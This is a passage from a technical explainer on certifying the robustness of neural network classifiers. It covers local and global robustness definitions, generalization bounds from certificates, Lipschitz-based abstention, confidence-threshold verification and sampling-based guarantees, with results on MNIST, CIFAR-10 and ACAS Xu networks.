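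The test images provide some evidence that it does. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits follows the 99% pattern for 1. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images of other digits will follow it. The bound doesn't cover a 7 that an attacker has altered to follow the pattern for 1.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. They took seven MNIST images for which the competition's verifiers had found adversarial examples, and required a constant prediction only at points in the ball around each image that follow the 99% pattern of its digit. The verifier proved this for all seven images at radius 0.05 and for six at radius 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they had to lower the threshold to 90% and considered only one wrong class for each image. The verifier then succeeded for six of seven images at radius 0.012 and for three at radius 0.12.

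### Smaller patterns and larger regions

Many units on the list turn out to be unnecessary for the proof. In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues removed units from the list one at a time and ran the verifier after each removal. If the proof still succeeded, the unit stayed off the list. The result is a minimal pattern, from which no further unit can go without breaking the proof. They report these figures for three digits:

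| Digit | Units in the full pattern | Test images covered | Units in the minimal pattern | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

The full pattern for 1 covers 70.1% here, although the earlier paper gives 84% for the same threshold. The minimal patterns cover far more than either figure. But a region that contains nearly all the 1s may not differ much from the set of all inputs that the network labels "1". The percentages also count only images of the right digit, so they don't measure how many images of other digits the larger regions contain.

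Volume tracked coverage poorly in the same experiment. When the pattern became minimal, the region for 0 grew about a hundred million times in volume, while its coverage rose from 71.5% to 98.8%. The volume figure is a rough estimate based on fitting a box inside each region.

For the digit 0, the search took 751 runs of the verifier, each with a five-minute limit, so up to about 63 hours in total. A faster variant that removes several units at a time needed about 30 runs and covered 93% to 94% of the test images. Verification was infeasible for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, so the team could estimate patterns for it but not prove anything about them.

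Certified balls around sampled inputs can leave large gaps even when each input has only a few values. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones whose network recommends a turn from a few measurements. For one kind of head-on encounter, Geng and colleagues compared how much of the area labeled "weak left" each method could verify. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.2% of it, a pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.4%, and a reduced version of that pattern covered 32.4%. More boxes could fill much of the remaining area here, but this is infeasible for images, which have far more dimensions.

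### The covering argument

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) gives a theorem that connects constant predictions around the samples to the error rate on new inputs, even though new images fall outside the certified balls. The theorem divides the input space into cells and compares each new input with the samples in its cell.

The first premise is that all possible pairs of an input and a label are divided into K cells before anyone sees the sample. It also requires that, within each cell, any two inputs are at most r apart and all pairs have the same label.

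Next, every sampled input needs a certificate of radius r. Any new input in the same cell as a sample then gets the same prediction as that sample. It also has the same true label, because each cell contains only one label, so the network is either right on both inputs or wrong on both. This holds even where a class boundary passes through a certified region, because inputs on the far side of the boundary belong to other cells.

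The samples must also be independent draws from the input distribution. The share of samples in each cell then approximates the cell's probability, and the remaining risk is that the sample represents some cells badly or misses them. Xu and Mannor add up the differences between the two over all K cells. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most

√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of samples. Errors match within every cell that contains a sample, so the error rate on the sample and the error rate on the whole distribution can't differ by more than this.

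The bound is usable for two-number inputs like those in the worked example. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and r is 0.1, a 10 by 10 grid of squares with two labels has 200 cells. With 60,000 certified samples and 95% confidence, the two error rates differ by at most 6.9 percentage points. If some samples have no certificate, a second version of the theorem adds their share to the bound, so certifying 80% of the samples raises the bound by 20 percentage points.

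An evaluator with a separate test set does not need this theorem. With 60,000 test inputs, the binomial interval extends less than half a percentage point either way, and computing it requires neither certificates nor cells. But that interval is invalid for the images a network was trained on, because training fits the network to them. Xu and Mannor's bound also holds for training images, so it could in principle turn certificates at those images into a guarantee about new ones.

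### Too many cells for images

For MNIST, the same grid has 10 intervals for each of 784 pixels. With ten labels, that makes 10⁷⁸⁵ cells. The theorem then limits the gap between the two error rates to about 10³⁹⁰. That gap can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information.

With 60,000 images, it falls below 1 only if K is smaller than about 43,000. That is enough to split the brightness range of each of 12 pixels, out of 784, into a dark half and a light half, with ten labels for each combination. The other 772 pixels could then take any value within a cell, and no useful classifier is constant over such a region.

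Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, greatly reduced the dependence on K. Most of the cells in a fine grid contain no samples, so they replaced K with T, the number of cells that contain at least one. The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. For error rates, the new bound on the gap is

(√2 + 1) · √(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n.

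On real datasets, they found that T, the number of occupied cells, was vanishingly small compared with K, the total number of cells. On MNIST, where K is 10⁷⁸⁵, this is true even if each of the 60,000 training images has its own cell. In that case, the bound falls from 10³⁹⁰ to about 3,700, which is still vacuous. Even if all the images of each digit shared one cell, leaving only ten occupied, the bound would be about 1.9. It remains this large because it depends on the natural logarithm of K, which is about 1,800, and 60,000 images are too few to offset that.

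Larger cells solve this problem, but they can be so large that a certificate at one input implies nothing about the rest of the cell. In one experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues reduced each image to three random weighted averages of its pixels and grouped images with similar averages. The images occupied fewer than 30 cells, which brings the formula below 0.2 for 60,000 images. But images in the same cell can show different digits, and their pixels can differ by much more than any certified radius.

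In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) measured the result of this trade-off for 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They divided the images into 10,000 cells by assigning each image to the closest of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs. The improved bound on the error rate was between 1.34 and 1.53, which is uninformative for every network because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Most of the excess came from the term for how much the network's errors vary within a cell. A single cell with both a right and a wrong prediction raises that term to its maximum of 1.

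Than and colleagues then weighted each cell by its number of images, so that a few bad cells would have little effect on the bound. This hardly helped, because in the networks they describe in detail, the cells with mixed results contained more than 99% of the training images.

Replacing the worst case in each cell with the average did give usable bounds. The tightest ranged from 44% to 63%, with 44% for the most accurate network, which is wrong on about 16% of test photographs. But calculating the averages requires labeled held-out images, and the same 50,000 images give the error rate directly, to within about 0.3 percentage points, with no certificate involved.

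### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The covering argument assumes no relationship between cells, so the network's behavior in one cell implies nothing about its behavior in another. For some distributions, the geometry connects the cells, and robustness at half of the inputs then limits errors across the whole distribution.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The squares of an input's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. If we cut the sphere in half through its center, in any direction, about 97% of the surface lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 of the cut. About 98.7% of the surface is either in a given half or within 0.1 of it. This is an example of concentration of measure, the property that any set with a fair share of the probability lies close to almost everything else.

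Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier has exact-in-the-ball robustness at x if every point within ε of x receives its own true label, which means that no point of E lies within ε of x. If this holds at more than half of the sphere, then less than half of the sphere lies within ε of E.

A classical theorem of geometry, the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, identifies the sets that have the fewest points nearby. Among all sets with the same share of the surface, a round cap has the smallest share of the surface within ε of it. E therefore can't be larger than the cap that grows to exactly half the sphere when we add everything within ε. The edge of that cap is about ε from the cut through the center, and its share of the surface is approximately

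Φ(−ε√500),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used in the smoothing formula. For ε = 0.1, this is about 1.3%. For ε = 0.2, it is about 4 in a million.

The result depends on the number of dimensions. On a sphere in three dimensions, the same reasoning with ε = 0.1 shows only that the classifier is wrong on at most 45% of the surface.

The limit on error comes from using the samples to estimate how often the classifier is robust, and it doesn't depend on how much of the sphere the certified regions cover. A region of radius 0.2 around one point contains less than 10⁻³⁵⁰ of the 500-dimensional sphere, and two random points are typically about 1.4 apart, so a new input will practically never land in a sampled point's region. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 points at random and proves for 560 of them that the classifier is correct everywhere within radius 0.2 (exact-in-the-ball robustness).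 With 95% confidence, the classifier is robust at more than half of the sphere, so it is wrong on at most about 4 inputs in a million. Showing the same by testing predictions alone would require about 750,000 inputs without an error.

### True labels on the sphere

Ordinary certificates can't replace the proofs in this example. Suppose the true class is A on one half of the sphere and B on the other. A classifier that always answers "A" has a certificate at every point, but at radius 0.1 it is exact-in-the-ball robust at only 1.3% of points, those of class A that are more than 0.1 from the boundary.

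Requiring a correct prediction at the center doesn't fix this, because about 97% of points lie within 0.1 of the true boundary, and a certified region around any of them contains points of both classes. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other division of the sphere into two equal classes can reduce that share.

For the same reason, if a classifier gives each of two answers on half of the sphere, its prediction can be constant within a distance of 0.1 around at most about 3% of points. On a concentrated distribution, a classifier that separates common classes can be certified at very few inputs.

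### Concentration in image data

If a network certifies most images from several common classes at a given radius, that is evidence that the images are not concentrated at that radius. One example is the MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues examined, which has a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. Its certified regions for different digits can't overlap, so any two correctly certified images of different digits are more than 0.8 apart.

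The certified images can be divided into two groups, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. Each group makes up at least 35% of the test set, and every image in one is more than 0.8 away from every image in the other, on a scale where no two images can be more than 1 apart. On the 500-dimensional sphere, where random points are typically 1.4 apart, two sets that each cover 35% of the surface can be at most about 0.03 apart. The premise of the sphere argument therefore fails badly for these digits as a whole.

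In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured concentration on image datasets by searching for sets that contain a given share of the images but have as few others as possible within the attacker's reach. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found sets that leave most images out of reach, so concentration could not explain why the best networks at the time were much less robust. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched a simpler family of sets, those on one side of a flat boundary, and found even less concentration.

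These measurements were meant to test whether adversarial examples are unavoidable, and weak concentration suggests they may not be. But weak concentration also limits what certificates can show, because a network's errors could then form a sizable set far from most images, and robustness at those images would not reveal that set.

The sphere argument might still work within each class. Suppose the images of each digit were spread over a separate 500-dimensional sphere, and the spheres were far apart. The true label would then be constant near every image, so a correct prediction with an ordinary certificate would be enough. Certificates of radius 0.1 at more than half the images of a digit would limit the error rate on that digit to 1.3%.

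Nobody knows whether real classes have this property, and samples alone can't easily establish it. Finding a slowly expanding set refutes concentration, but a search can miss such a set, and a network's errors can form a set of any shape. Handwritten digits also give a reason to doubt that real classes have the property. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and others don't, so a network could get every barred 7 wrong and still have correct, certified predictions for all the unbarred ones.

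## Robustness demanded of every possible input

Global robustness avoids the dependence on sampled inputs by covering every input from the start. The simplest version takes the formula for local robustness and lets both inputs vary:

for every x and every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x).

Only a classifier that gives all inputs the same label has this property.

### Why the simplest version fails

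Suppose F has the property for some ε above zero and labels an input u "A". The straight line from u to any other input v can be divided into steps of length at most ε. The label is the same at both ends of each step, so v is also labeled A. Every input therefore has the label A. The argument works for any ε, however small, because a smaller ε only means more steps. It also works on any connected input space, since a chain of such steps joins any two of its points.

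Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result and extend it to inputs that vary in fixed steps, such as digital images, provided ε is at least one step. If ε is 8/255, at most 32 changes, each no larger than ε, turn any photograph into any other of the same size. If a network labels one photograph a cat and another a dog, two consecutive images in this sequence get different labels.

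### The claim that certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the result with a classifier that reads a single number. Its training data are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The classifier, fitted with standard software, switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The training point closest to this boundary is 0.7, with a certified radius of about 0.0054. At ε = 0.005, all five training points therefore have certificates, but an input at the boundary has no certified radius.

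From this they conclude that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" and that verdicts of "robust" in the verification competition must be incorrect. They take their definition of certified robustness from the 2019 smoothing paper by Cohen and colleagues, whose introduction describes a guarantee for any input. That definition is impossible to meet if it is read as promising one fixed radius at every input.

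Each of the competition's verdicts applies only to a named image and a stated radius, and smoothing doesn't guarantee a fixed radius either. In the example, the prediction is constant within 0.0054 of 0.7, even though there is a boundary at 0.6946. The example does show that certificates at all five training points don't imply that the classifier is robust.

Boundary inputs may also be rare. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of them lie within 0.005 of the boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and object that a distribution inferred from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and that unlikely inputs remain possible. The first objection applies to methods that need a model of the distribution, but a test-set percentage needs only independent draws. The second is stronger, because an attacker who can choose the starting input can choose one at the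 boundary.

A third reply is to let the classifier refuse inputs near the decision boundary, an option Izza and Marques-Silva acknowledge. This leads to a global property that useful classifiers can have. Other workable definitions of global robustness limit how much the scores may change, or apply only to confident predictions.

### Limits on how much a score may change

Izza and Marques-Silva trace one relaxed definition to Reluplex, a verifier from 2017. It drops the predicted class and restricts the network's scores instead:

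for every x and every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ δ.

Here fᵢ is one of the network's outputs. In the worked example, the score 2a − b changes by at most 3ε between any two inputs ε apart in the largest-change measure, so the property holds with δ = 3ε. The predicted class can still change, because a score of 0.05 may become −0.05. The definition suits networks whose output is a quantity, such as the acceleration command in a cruise control system.

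To prove this kind of robustness, a verifier runs two copies of the network, one on x and one on x′, and bounds the difference between corresponding units layer by layer. If a ReLU unit's input is higher by t in one copy, its output is higher by between 0 and t. This holds for every x, so the bound can cover the whole input space. Like interval propagation, the bound can be loose, giving 5ε instead of 3ε for the two-layer version of 2a − b.

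Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran such a method on graphics processors in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*. In preliminary experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they obtained bounds for networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden units. They also added the bound to the training objective, which made it more than ten times tighter for one CIFAR-10 network but lowered that network's test accuracy.

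*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, from August 2026, adds a search to this approach. When the bounds on the differences are inconclusive, its tool, SABRE, picks a unit and considers separately the cases where its input is higher in one copy and where it is higher in the other. The results below include the problems that an earlier method, RaVeN, solved without any splitting:

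| Task | Units | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 109 (47%) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 85 (54%) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 50 (32%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 33 (21%) |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 (36%) |

The time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours per problem. On CIFAR-10, the older strategy of splitting on whether a single unit is on or off solved more problems than SABRE did.

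For images, "global" robustness in these experiments covers only a small box around one chosen image. Both x and x′ must lie at most 12/256 from that image and at most 3/256 from each other. The MNIST distances measured by Geng and colleagues show that a new photograph or digit is very unlikely to fall inside the box.

### Abstaining between classes

Leino and colleagues define global robustness in terms of the predicted class but allow the classifier to abstain. For any two inputs at most ε apart, the classifier must give both the same class or abstain on at least one. The predicted class can then change across the input space, as long as inputs given different classes are more than ε apart and the classifier abstains in between.

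If an operator rejects every input that lacks a certificate of radius ε/2, any two accepted inputs with different predictions are more than ε apart, because their certified regions can't overlap.

Pointwise certificates can therefore give a guarantee that covers every possible input, provided that the operator tries to certify each input during use and rejects those that can't be certified. Certifying only the test images doesn't give this guarantee. Most verifiers are too slow for this use, because each new input may take minutes or hours. Leino and colleagues reduce this time to almost nothing with a Lipschitz bound.

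### From a Lipschitz bound to every input

A Lipschitz bound on the score of class i is a number Kᵢ such that

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ Kᵢ · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose the network predicts class j at x. Within a distance r, the score of j can fall by at most Kⱼr, and the score of a rival i can rise by at most Kᵢr. The prediction cannot change if, for every rival,

fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) > (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r.

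The classifier answers when this condition holds and abstains otherwise. Checking the condition takes only the scores at x, because the developer computes K once for all inputs, after training. With r = ε/2, every answer has a certificate of radius ε/2, so the classifier is globally robust at ε.

In the worked example, class A has the score 2a − b and class B has the score 0. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 2a − b is √5, the length of its weight vector. For global robustness at ε = 0.2, r is 0.1, so the classifier labels an input A if 2a − b is above 0.224, labels it B if 2a − b is below −0.224, and abstains otherwise. It labels (0.6, 0.3) A, because the score there is 0.9, and abstains at (0.4, 0.7), where the score is 0.1. The abstention strip is 0.2 wide, which proves, without sampling any inputs, that every input labeled A is more than 0.2 from every input labeled B.

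The strip covers about 21% of the square in which a and b lie between 0 and 1, but how often the classifier abstains in practice depends on where real inputs lie. It may abstain on almost none of them if they cluster far from the boundary, or on almost all of them if they cluster near the boundary.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so Leino and colleagues bound it by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. A ReLU layer has a factor of at most 1. In the two-layer version of 2a − b, the first layer, which computes 3a and a + b, has a factor of about 3.18, and the subtraction that follows has a factor of about 1.41. Their product is 4.50, roughly twice the true constant of √5, because the direction that the first layer stretches most isn't the one to which the second layer responds most strongly. Using the product instead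 of √5 reduces the certified radius at (0.6, 0.3) from 0.40 to 0.20.

The method is useless on networks with standard training. Leino and colleagues found that the Lipschitz constant of one such CIFAR-10 network was at least 11 million, so no realistic gap between scores could satisfy the condition. They therefore trained networks with an extra output for abstaining and counted abstention as an error on every training image. Training had to keep the Lipschitz bound small to avoid this penalty. The bound for the CIFAR-10 network trained this way was 15.8, and its true constant was at least 11.0.

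A single global constant need not certify fewer inputs than local constants fitted to each region. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify some finite set of inputs, there is another classifier that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies all of them with one global constant. Its score grows steadily with distance from the boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem guarantees that this classifier exists, but training may not find it.

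The method certified the CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. The method also works on large networks, because the bound needs only one factor per layer. The guarantee depends on K being a true upper bound, and Tobler and colleagues showed that the original software did not always ensure this.

### Robustness above a confidence threshold

The definitions above either ignore the predicted class or require a special rule for abstention. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the confidence that most classifiers already report. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of them. The paper's property requires that if x has confidence above a threshold κ, every input within ε of x gets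 the same class as x.

Every confident input then has a certificate of radius ε, which the user can infer from the confidence without running a verifier. Inputs close to a boundary usually have low confidence, so the property doesn't apply to them.

To prove it, the team joined two copies of the network into one larger network and passed it to Marabou, an existing verifier. Marabou handles only piecewise-linear functions, so they replaced softmax with an approximation. The approximation is almost exact for two classes, but its error can reach about 0.34 for five classes and about 0.51 for ten, which is more than the gap between a confidence of 0.5 and certainty.

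They tested the method on four networks with at most 50 units, which predict credit risk, income, reoffending and bar exam results from tables of personal data. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the network robust at thresholds above 0.75, even for large changes to the inputs.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, introduced a faster tool, TwoSafe, and a weaker property. Under the 2024 property, an input classified as "dog" with high confidence can't be close to one classified as "cat" with low confidence. This is stricter than necessary if the operator discards low-confidence predictions. The new property applies only when the network's confidence is above the threshold on both inputs. It is the same as the property of Leino and colleagues for a classifier that abstains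 at low confidence. But it doesn't certify high-confidence inputs, because a small change to one may still make the network predict another class with low confidence.

TwoSafe represents a set of inputs by a center and a list of directions in which points can move away from it. It passes two such sets through the network together with a bound on their difference. Some results with a limit of two hours were:

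| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Confidence above | One input confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | undecided | proved, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | undecided | proved, 115 min |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
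| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | undecided | proved, 11 s |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | undecided | refuted, 11 s |

The human activity network recognizes walking, standing and similar activities from wearable sensors. Its proofs cover the whole input range, from −1 to 1 for each of 561 values, so an ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of that range. The number of units is a poor guide to how hard these networks are to verify. ACAS Xu has fewer units but arranges them in six layers, and the activity network was trained in a way that tends to make verification easier. The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only part of the input space, because three of the five inputs are confined to narrow bands.

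A confidence threshold can be too low or too high to be useful. In a two-class network, every input off the decision boundary has confidence above 0.5. By the argument about short steps, a network that satisfies the 2024 property at a threshold of 0.5 must therefore give every input in a connected region the same class. If the threshold is so high that no input exceeds it, the network satisfies both properties automatically. TwoSafe found inputs above the threshold for every network except the one for ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not apply to any input.

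Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a two-class network's scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it lowers a confidence of 99% to about 51%. Unless the gap between some input's two scores was originally enormous, no input would then reach 60% confidence, and the network would satisfy the property at that threshold without being any more robust. A proof that covers only inputs above a threshold therefore means little unless we also know what share of real inputs exceed it.

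### The smallest margin that guarantees robustness

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by the margin, the top score minus the second-highest. They search for the smallest margin above which no allowed change can alter the prediction, instead of testing one threshold. Their tool, VHAGaR, also handles changes such as blackening a square or shifting the image.

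VHAGaR describes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU unit has one such variable, which records whether the unit is on. The solver looks for the largest margin an input can have while an allowed change can still alter its prediction. It can stop at any time and give lower and upper bounds on that margin.

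Two additions made the search about 79 times faster. One uses known relations between the copies. For instance, blackening a square can only lower pixel values, so a unit with positive weights can't receive a larger input from the altered image. The other runs an attack before the solver starts, finding vulnerable inputs with large margins that rule out lower answers.

The networks had between 20 and 2,077 units. The table gives the proved thresholds for three MNIST networks as percentages of the largest margin that any input can reach, averaged over pairs of an original class and a wrong one. The last column gives the largest margin of any image in the dataset on the same scale:

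| Units | Allowed change | Proved threshold | Largest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every pixel by 0.05 | 58% | 73% |
| 100 | Every pixel by 0.1 | 81% | 73% |
| 550 | Every pixel by 0.05 | 44% | 30% |
| 550 | Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 30% |
| 2,077 | Every pixel by 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 99% | 42% |

If the proved threshold is higher than the largest margin in the dataset, the guarantee is valid but typically covers no real digits, only other inputs with large enough margins. This happens for the 550-unit network when every pixel can change by 0.05. If the threshold is lower, the guarantee covers some digits, but the table doesn't show how many.

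Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the threshold from 70,000 dataset images. For the network with 550 units and changes of 0.05, the largest margin among the vulnerable images they found was 12%. VHAGaR found a vulnerable input with a margin of 23%, so the estimate from images alone was much too low. For shifts, the two margins were 19% and 93%.

This is direct evidence that robustness at sampled inputs doesn't extend to all inputs. But VHAGaR searches every possible arrangement of pixels, and the vulnerable inputs it finds may be meaningless noise. Nobody has a formal description of meaningful images that would exclude this noise, so a user who expects only digits may get a far stricter threshold than necessary.

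### Accuracy and abstention rates

None of these definitions depends on the true label, so a globally robust classifier can be wrong on every input. Leino and colleagues note that a classifier satisfies their property if it abstains on every input.

The proof therefore has to come with two percentages: the share of real inputs that the classifier answers and the share of those answers that are right. Both depend on the input distribution, so an evaluator must estimate them from a sample, with the same margins of error as certified robust accuracy.

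Published results often leave these percentages uncertain. The CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues classified 77.0% of the test images correctly when it had to answer every time, and 58.4% both correctly and with a certificate of radius 36/255. It therefore abstained on at least the 18.6% of images that it classified correctly without a certificate, and on 41.6% if none of its wrong predictions had a certificate either. Between 72% and 100% of the answers it gave were right.

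LipNeXt, the 2026 network of Hu and colleagues, does much better. It has 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified robust accuracy at the same radius, so a version that abstains on any input without a certificate would abstain on between 11.0% and 18.3% of the test images, and between 92% and 100% of its answers would be right. In both networks, any two inputs that receive different answers are more than 72/255 apart, including inputs that look nothing like CIFAR-10 images.

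An operator can also measure the abstention rate during use, without labels, by counting refusals.

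## Guarantees for all but a small share of inputs

A claim about every possible input is false if it fails on even one meaningless pattern of pixels. A weaker guarantee allows exceptions, as long as a random input is unlikely to be one. An evaluator can establish this guarantee by drawing random inputs and checking the region around each. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to networks with up to 9.5 million parameters.

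### A radius and a confidence for each input

They start from the 2024 property of Athavale and colleagues, which requires the predicted class to stay the same within a distance ρ of every input with confidence at least κ. To test it, they represent each input by its radius (the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction) and its confidence (the largest softmax output).

Each input is then a point in a plane, with radius on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. For a given ρ and κ, an input is a counterexample if its radius is below ρ and its confidence is at least κ, which places it in the upper-left corner of the plane. The exact property holds if no input lands in that corner. The relaxed property only limits the share of confident inputs that land there.

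If ρ and κ are fixed in advance, the zero-failure bound is enough. If about 53,000 random inputs include no counterexample, then with 99.5% confidence fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs are counterexamples. But an evaluator rarely knows in advance which radius a network can achieve. The bound doesn't apply if the evaluator looks at the sample first and then picks a pair of ρ and κ with no counterexamples in it, because some pairs will have none by luck.

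### Epsilon-nets

Blohm and colleagues therefore need a sample that works for all corners at once. For this they use an ε-net, which *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) credits to Haussler and Welzl in 1987. An ε-net for a family of regions is a finite set of points that includes at least one point from every region whose probability is at least ε. In this section, ε is a share of inputs and ρ is the distance. If the sample is an ε-net for the corners, any corner without a sampled point has a probability below ε, even if the evaluator chose that corner after seeing the data.

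The necessary sample size depends on how flexible the family of regions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. Corners have VC dimension 2. For example, suppose one input has radius 0.1 and confidence 0.7, and another has radius 0.2 and confidence 0.9. One corner contains only the first, another only the second, another both, and another neither. Corners can't pick out every subset of three inputs, because any corner that contains both the input with the largest radius and the input with the lowest confidence also contains the rest.

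To see where the sample size comes from, imagine drawing 2s inputs and dealing them at random into two halves. If the first half misses a corner with probability ε or more, the second half will almost certainly have at least εs/2 inputs in it. But the chance that random dealing puts that many inputs from one corner all into the second half is at most 2^(−εs/2). There are infinitely many corners, but because the VC dimension is 2, they pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the 2s inputs. The probability that the first half fails to be an ε-net is therefore at most about

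(2s)² · 2^(−εs/2).

For ε = 0.0001 and s = 989,534, the first factor is about 3.9 × 10¹² and the second is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Their product is 0.5%.

### The theorem

As with exact proofs, the result means little if hardly any input reaches the confidence threshold. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find κ_max, the highest threshold that at least a fraction p_min of all inputs reaches. For p_min = 1%, they take the threshold that about 1.3% of the sampled inputs reach, which leaves room for sampling error.

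Their theorem then makes the following statement with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ and every κ up to κ_max. If the sample contains no input with radius below ρ and confidence of at least κ, then

Pr(radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

Half of δ covers the chance that the sample isn't an ε-net, and the other half covers an error in estimating κ_max.

Dividing by p_min converts a share of all inputs into a share of confident inputs. With ε = 0.0001, counterexamples make up less than 0.01% of all inputs. If only 1% of inputs reach the threshold, counterexamples could be up to 1% of the confident ones, but if half of all inputs reach it, they could be at most 0.02%.

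The result is a curve whose value at each confidence κ is the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. If the value is 0.02 at κ = 0.9, fewer than 1% of inputs with confidence of at least 0.9 have a radius below 0.02. A user can look up the radius for a new input's confidence on the curve without running a verifier.

The 1% applies to the whole group above the threshold, so the share may be higher among inputs with confidence very close to 0.9. A second result covers all confidence levels together. The curve is a step function, and the share of all inputs whose radius falls below it is less than ε times the number of steps. With 60 steps and ε = 0.0001, that share is less than 0.6%.

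### Why the number of pixels drops out

The sample size depends only on ε, δ and the VC dimension of the corners. Image size doesn't affect it, because a small MNIST digit and a full-sized ImageNet photograph each become a single point in the same plane. The network's size and the number of classes don't affect it either.

The covering argument of Xu and Mannor needed astronomically many cells because it used each sample to predict the network's behavior at nearby inputs. An ε-net in the plane only limits how often a certain combination of radius and confidence occurs, regardless of which inputs are near each other, much as a poll of 1,000 voters is about equally precise for a small country and a large one. Each local check still takes more computation as the image and the network grow, and the sample has to come from the input distribution.

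### The price of covering every threshold

With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 samples. That is about 19 times the 53,000 that suffice for the same ε and a failure probability of 0.5% when a single pair of ρ and κ is fixed in advance. The extra samples allow any pair to be chosen afterwards.

Most users could get nearly the same freedom with fewer samples. If κ is fixed, the corners for different values of ρ are nested, and 53,000 samples are enough for all of them. An evaluator who fixes 100 confidence levels in advance and chooses the radii afterwards needs about 99,000 samples, by the union bound. The general theorem requires ten times as many because it holds for any family of regions with VC dimension 2 and doesn't use the simple shape of corners.

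### Tests on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues trained four kinds of network, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They trained five copies of each in the ordinary way and five on adversarially altered images. To measure radii in the largest-change measure, they used two local checks. One was PGD, an attack that changes an image in many small steps until the prediction flips. The other was auto_LiRPA, a verifier based on bound propagation, which they ran at different distances to find the largest one it could prove. The settings were as follows:

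| | PGD attack | auto_LiRPA verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per run | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| ε | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| p_min | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Limit on counterexamples among confident inputs | 1% | 5% |
| Datasets | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
| Slowest network, average time per run | 5.1 hours | 4.1 hours |

Each of 230 runs computed a curve and compared it with the 10,000 test images. A run was consistent with the guarantee if it passed two checks. The share of test images below the curve could not exceed the limit at any confidence threshold, and the total number below the curve had to fit the result about steps. Both checks were passed by 211 runs.

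Nine of the other 19 failed the first check, with shares of up to 1.7% against a limit of 1%. Noise may partly explain these failures, since only about 130 test images reach the highest thresholds, and two images out of 130 is already more than 1%. The other ten failed the second check.

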